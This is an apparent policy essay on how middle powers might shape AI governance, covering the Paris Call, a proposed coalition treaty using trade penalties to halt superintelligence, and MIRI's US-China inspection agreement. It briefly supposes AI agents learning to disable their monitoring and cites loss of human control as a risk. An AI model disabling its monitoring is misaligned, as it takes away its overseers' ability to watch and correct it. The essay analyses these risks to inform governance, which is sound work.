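On November 9, 2026, Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

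Capri argues that it is now up to middle powers to build international safety rules, and that they will have to work closely with Silicon Valley to do so. The Paris Call follows that approach, whose main weakness is that companies can decline anything they dislike. OpenAI and Anthropic already gave British and American testers access to their models, so a promise of testing "where appropriate" adds little. The alerts could be more useful, although a company can send them without delaying a release. If one company discovers that its agents have learned to disable their monitoring, its competitors could check their own agents the same day.

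### Pooling compute and money

Countries outside the United States and China together have nearly twice China's share of the world's compute, although *Europe 2031* forecasts that the two shares will be equal in 2031. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with that smaller share, so a bloc of middle powers that pooled all its compute could conceivably become a third contender. In the simplest race model, an additional contender makes every contender less careful.

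However, American companies own or rent much of this compute, and the middle powers have not raised the money to build frontier models. Canada's stake in Cohere is about 0.2% of the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a group of democracies would need to build them together. Segal doubts that middle powers can create an AI world with more than two centres, particularly if building models keeps requiring enormous resources and the best models start helping to develop their successors.

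A bloc could instead use its combined influence to make the leaders in AI change course, without building a frontier model itself. The Canadian-German alliance gives its members alternatives to American suppliers, which would make a cut-off less harmful, but it makes no demands about how fast anyone develops AI. The coalition that *Europe 2031* calls for also aims to secure access to AI. For now, middle powers that pool their resources are not a third competitor in the race, and they put little pressure on the leaders to change course.

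### The Vassal's Wager

The most ambitious proposal for a counterweight comes from researchers at the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, they first predicted what would happen without one. Like supporters of the dominance doctrine, they assume that the leader will keep getting further ahead once AI does most AI research. They expect the race to end in one of three ways: one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, humans lose control of AI, or a losing country attacks the leader and starts a major war.

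Middle powers could do little about any of these outcomes on their own. The researchers accept that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the leaders by withholding chips or chipmaking machines, but they expect the great powers to replace these supplies within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would not be very credible because it is all or nothing and it would be hard to specify which research would trigger it.

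A middle power may therefore ally itself with one great power and hope that it wins, which the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". Chatham House describes a milder version, in which a country commits fully to one side's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. That can be a sensible bargain if AI remains an ordinary technology. With superintelligence, it works only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's independence. If the chances of these were 70%, 80%, 80% and 70%, the chance of all four would be about 31%.

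The last condition is hard to secure because the ally could not enforce a promise. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if its AI made that easy. The paper leaves many questions open, including whether an agreement among several countries could bind the United States more tightly than a promise it made alone.

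### A treaty to stop superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the same researchers, proposes a treaty whose members would submit to inspections to verify that they were not developing superintelligence. The paper suggests using inspection rules such as those in MIRI's draft agreement. Its own contribution is a way to pressure countries that don't join, including the United States and China.

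The first measures are trade restrictions. Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If Halvia joined, its cooling firm could no longer sell components to American data centres, and its ministries would have to give up their American models. The researchers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. It bans members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

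Under the treaty, penalties would rise as a country outside the inspections moved on to more dangerous research. Members would begin with stricter export controls, move to targeted sanctions and broad embargoes, and finally isolate the country economically. The treaty would define each breach and its penalty in advance, so a government would know what penalty a given project would bring. Because all members would respond together, that government would have to spread any retaliation across the whole membership.

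At the top of the scale, members would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could then claim a right of self-defence that might include sabotage or military strikes on another country's AI programme. The researchers justify this by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other for decades because neither can destroy the other without risking retaliation, whereas the first country to automate AI research might soon have nothing to fear from any other.

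### Who could bring the treaty into force

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. That is about $23 trillion on the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, and about 1.6 billion people on United Nations estimates. Until it took effect, countries could sign without paying the costs or provoking the great powers.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | In force? |
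|---|---|---|---|
| The EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Mexico, Australia, Türkiye and Indonesia | 22% | 30% | Yes |

The economic condition is easier to meet than the population condition. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* notes that the EU's economy is larger than China's at current prices. The EU needs only one or two rich partners to pass 20%. The population condition is harder because the rich democracies have so few people. India's membership would solve this. Without India, the six rich members in the table would need all four of the populous countries listed there, and the treaty would be put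 on hold if any of those four refused.

India seems unlikely to be a founding member of a middle-power coalition. It joined the American-led Pax Silica group in February, and its technology companies rely heavily on American models and customers. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have less to lose in AI, but the United States could offer each of them a great deal to stay out.

The two thresholds are also a poor measure of leverage over chips. The EU and India would control ASML's lithography machines but not the factories in Taiwan or the memory makers in South Korea. Taiwan has 0.3% of the world's people and less than 1% of its GDP, so it would add little to either total, yet its refusal to join would weaken the export controls far more than Nigeria's would. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would also need a special arrangement to join.

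### How the great powers are supposed to join

The researchers expect the coalition's growth to attract more members, because each new member enlarges the market that outsiders lose access to. They argue that at some point the United States or China could badly damage the other by joining, since the one left out would face the rest of the world alone, and that both countries would do better by cooperating than by racing.

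China might be tempted to join first. It has far less compute than the United States, so a verified halt would stop a race it could well lose. It already does without EUV machines and most advanced American chips, whereas the United States depends on everything the coalition could withhold. But if China joined a bloc that was cutting off supplies to the United States, Washington would probably see the bloc as a Chinese alliance rather than a safety agreement, and Japan and Taiwan might then leave.

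The coalition's pressure can tip the two powers into stopping together only if each already believes that this would be better than racing ahead alone, roughly as in a stag hunt. The trade restrictions cannot create that belief. A government that thinks superintelligence will bring permanent dominance may prefer a few years of isolation to joining.

### Whether the coalition would hold together

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht discusses what appears to be this proposal. He calls it "admirably honest" about what it would take to force the leaders to stop, but thinks it shows that the task is hopeless. He argues that members would have no way to back out gradually, that any one of them could gain a lot by defecting, and that their governments have little in common politically.

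The United States could put pressure on coalition members separately, threatening one with tariffs and offering another cheap access to frontier models. Canada has already faced this kind of pressure. Research Money's *The Short Report* (2026) reported that trade talks between Canada and the United States collapsed in August. A week later, Canada said it would match American tariffs "dollar for dollar" and gave its businesses C$7.5 billion in help. Canada was willing to resist at considerable cost over its existing exports, but it would be harder to ask voters for the same sacrifice to prevent something that does not exist yet.

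One of the paper's authors conceded this point in a reply to a critic and suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. Such penalties might deter members from leaving, but they would also make cautious governments less willing to join. The author put more weight on conviction, arguing that a country that joined for shallow reasons would be easy to bribe, while leaders would be hard to tempt if they believed that even the best outcome of an American victory would be the end of their state's independence.

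A failed attempt could also leave a country worse off. Suppose joining the coalition angered the patron and cut the chance that the patron would later respect the country's independence from 70% to 40%. The Vassal's Wager would then succeed only 18% of the time, instead of 31%. On these invented odds, joining makes sense only if the coalition has at least a 16% chance of success. Leicht would put that chance far lower, while the researchers would say the wager's chance of success is much lower than 31%.

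Members would also lose the best models. The Canadian government cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year. If half of that gain depended on foreign models, which is a guess, Canada would lose roughly C$5 billion to C$18 billion in the first year, and more each year after. Banks and power companies would lose the strongest tools for finding flaws in their own software, while attackers in other countries would keep them. Members could fall back on models from Cohere and France's Mistral, and on open-weight models they had already downloaded. Canada's stake in Cohere would therefore reduce its losses from joining the treaty, although Canada did not buy the stake for that reason.

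The researchers do not deny these costs, but they argue that the alternatives are human extinction, permanent domination by one country or a major war, and that a smaller loss of income is worth accepting to avoid them. Only people who think those outcomes are reasonably likely will find this persuasive. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but their government is paying Cohere to build far more advanced models. Ministers evidently do not think larger models are dangerous enough that everyone should stop building them.

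The argument about domination may persuade more governments, since a minister who dismisses the risk of extinction can still fear living under an American or Chinese monopoly. But a government with that fear could instead follow Forethought's plan and keep its access to American models. The plan's leverage comes from chips, factories, robots and nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

Leicht accepts that opinion could change, and thinks countries important to the chip industry might try to halt AI development if it threatened them badly enough, even though this would be "economically suicidal". He wants middle powers to avoid reaching that point by preparing for AI's effects on jobs and security. The researchers, by contrast, want the coalition ready before such a crisis, because they expect pressure to become less effective as superintelligence gets closer.

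### Whether threats would slow the race

If a coalition spent several years gathering signatures, its treaty would in that time speed up the buildout it was meant to stop, because the great powers would have time to prepare. Chinese factories apparently stockpiled Dutch chipmaking machines before export rules tightened, and American companies could stockpile machines, memory and chips as the coalition's membership approached 20%. The US government would also spend more on domestic chip factories.

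The restrictions would hurt the United States more than China, at least at first. A shrinking lead in compute might make American developers less careful while the coalition was asking them to stop.

Losing sales would matter less than losing access to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of about $96 billion a year. If a quarter of that came from coalition members, which is again a guess, a boycott would cost the two companies $24 billion a year. That would hurt them because they spend so much on compute, but the US government could replace the lost income if it considered the race vital.

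A critic told the researchers that leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The paper similarly concludes that trade pressure works best early and that even complete isolation might fail later. A co-author replied that members would probably have to carry out some of the treaty's penalties. Even in the worst case, the co-author thought, economic measures could slow the leaders long enough for middle powers to organise military deterrence, which might well succeed.

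That reply raises the risk of war. The UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, and members of a new treaty cannot widen that right against countries that have not accepted it. The usual test for striking first comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed the border from Canada and destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, that was supplying rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an act required a need that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate. A training run that lasts for months does leave time to deliberate. The researchers would answer that a strike would come too late if countries waited until the danger was instant.

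The danger the treaty would add depends on what states would do without it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries will forcibly stop any rival that gets close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even strikes on its power supply. If they are right, the great powers already threaten each other in this way, and a treaty with published limits could prevent an accidental war. Otherwise, the treaty would introduce a threat of force between allies. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, and an American government that found French agents sabotaging a data centre would have to guess how far France would escalate.

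Leicht also worries that campaigning for the coalition could make a voluntary agreement between the United States and China harder to reach, even if no one signs on. He argues that open talk of using foreign governments to restrain American companies has already made Washington more hostile to international agreements on AI. He thinks the US government would see this proposal as an attempt to regulate the American economy without asking American voters.

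### MIRI would start with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years, wants the same halt but would start with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two countries found the agreement and sit on the executive council that governs it. They would then offer other countries security and access to permitted AI in return for joining, and sanction those that still refused.

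Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause would last longer, but the next country would probably reach the same level within a couple of years. Middle powers therefore matter in this plan mainly because they could overtake the leaders during a pause, which gives the United States and China a reason to include them.

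The draft would ban developers from training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. In about a month, a thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach the upper limit, and ten would reach the lower one. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

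Governments would enforce these limits by finding existing AI chips, moving them into monitored data centres and tracking new ones from the factory. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running permitted models or training new ones. The agreement would also ban research that led towards superintelligence, because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same compute. That ban is harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and these could miss a small team working on algorithms.

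Canada would have to change its plans under such rules. Its government wants its partners to be able to reach a data centre size of at least 100 megawatts. A centre that size could hold about 70,000 H100s and pass the upper limit in around ten hours. Cohere could keep running its existing models for customers but could not build the much more advanced ones that Carney is funding. LawZero's researchers would need permission for large experiments, and some of their work might count as forbidden research.

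MIRI's plan avoids the weakest part of the middle-power treaty, the need to coerce the two strongest countries. But it depends on both already wanting to stop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and offer a staged version that could begin with smaller steps. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could leak secrets. The talks between Trump and Xi in 2026 produced a channel for reporting incidents but no limit on training.

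MIRI argues that rivals might agree to its plan because enemies have formed wartime coalitions before. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together after years of hostility, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Those coalitions faced an army that had already attacked or was about to, whereas superintelligence has no army and many of the people closest to it expect to benefit. MIRI believes the threat will become clearer with time. Because some powerful people would keep building whatever the penalty, its draft does not rely on deterrence and provides for disrupting a project that refuses to stop, by force if necessary. In MIRI's plan, the United States and China would enforce the rule against much weaker countries.

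The two plans could be combined. MIRI's plan provides the inspections that the middle-power treaty needs, and the treaty offers a way to press Washington and Beijing if they never agree on their own. Middle powers could also help develop the inspections before choosing between the plans. Canada and Germany, for instance, could register the chips in their largest data centres and let foreign experts practise checking how those chips are used. This would threaten nobody and would give American and Chinese negotiators a tested method if they ever decided to use one.
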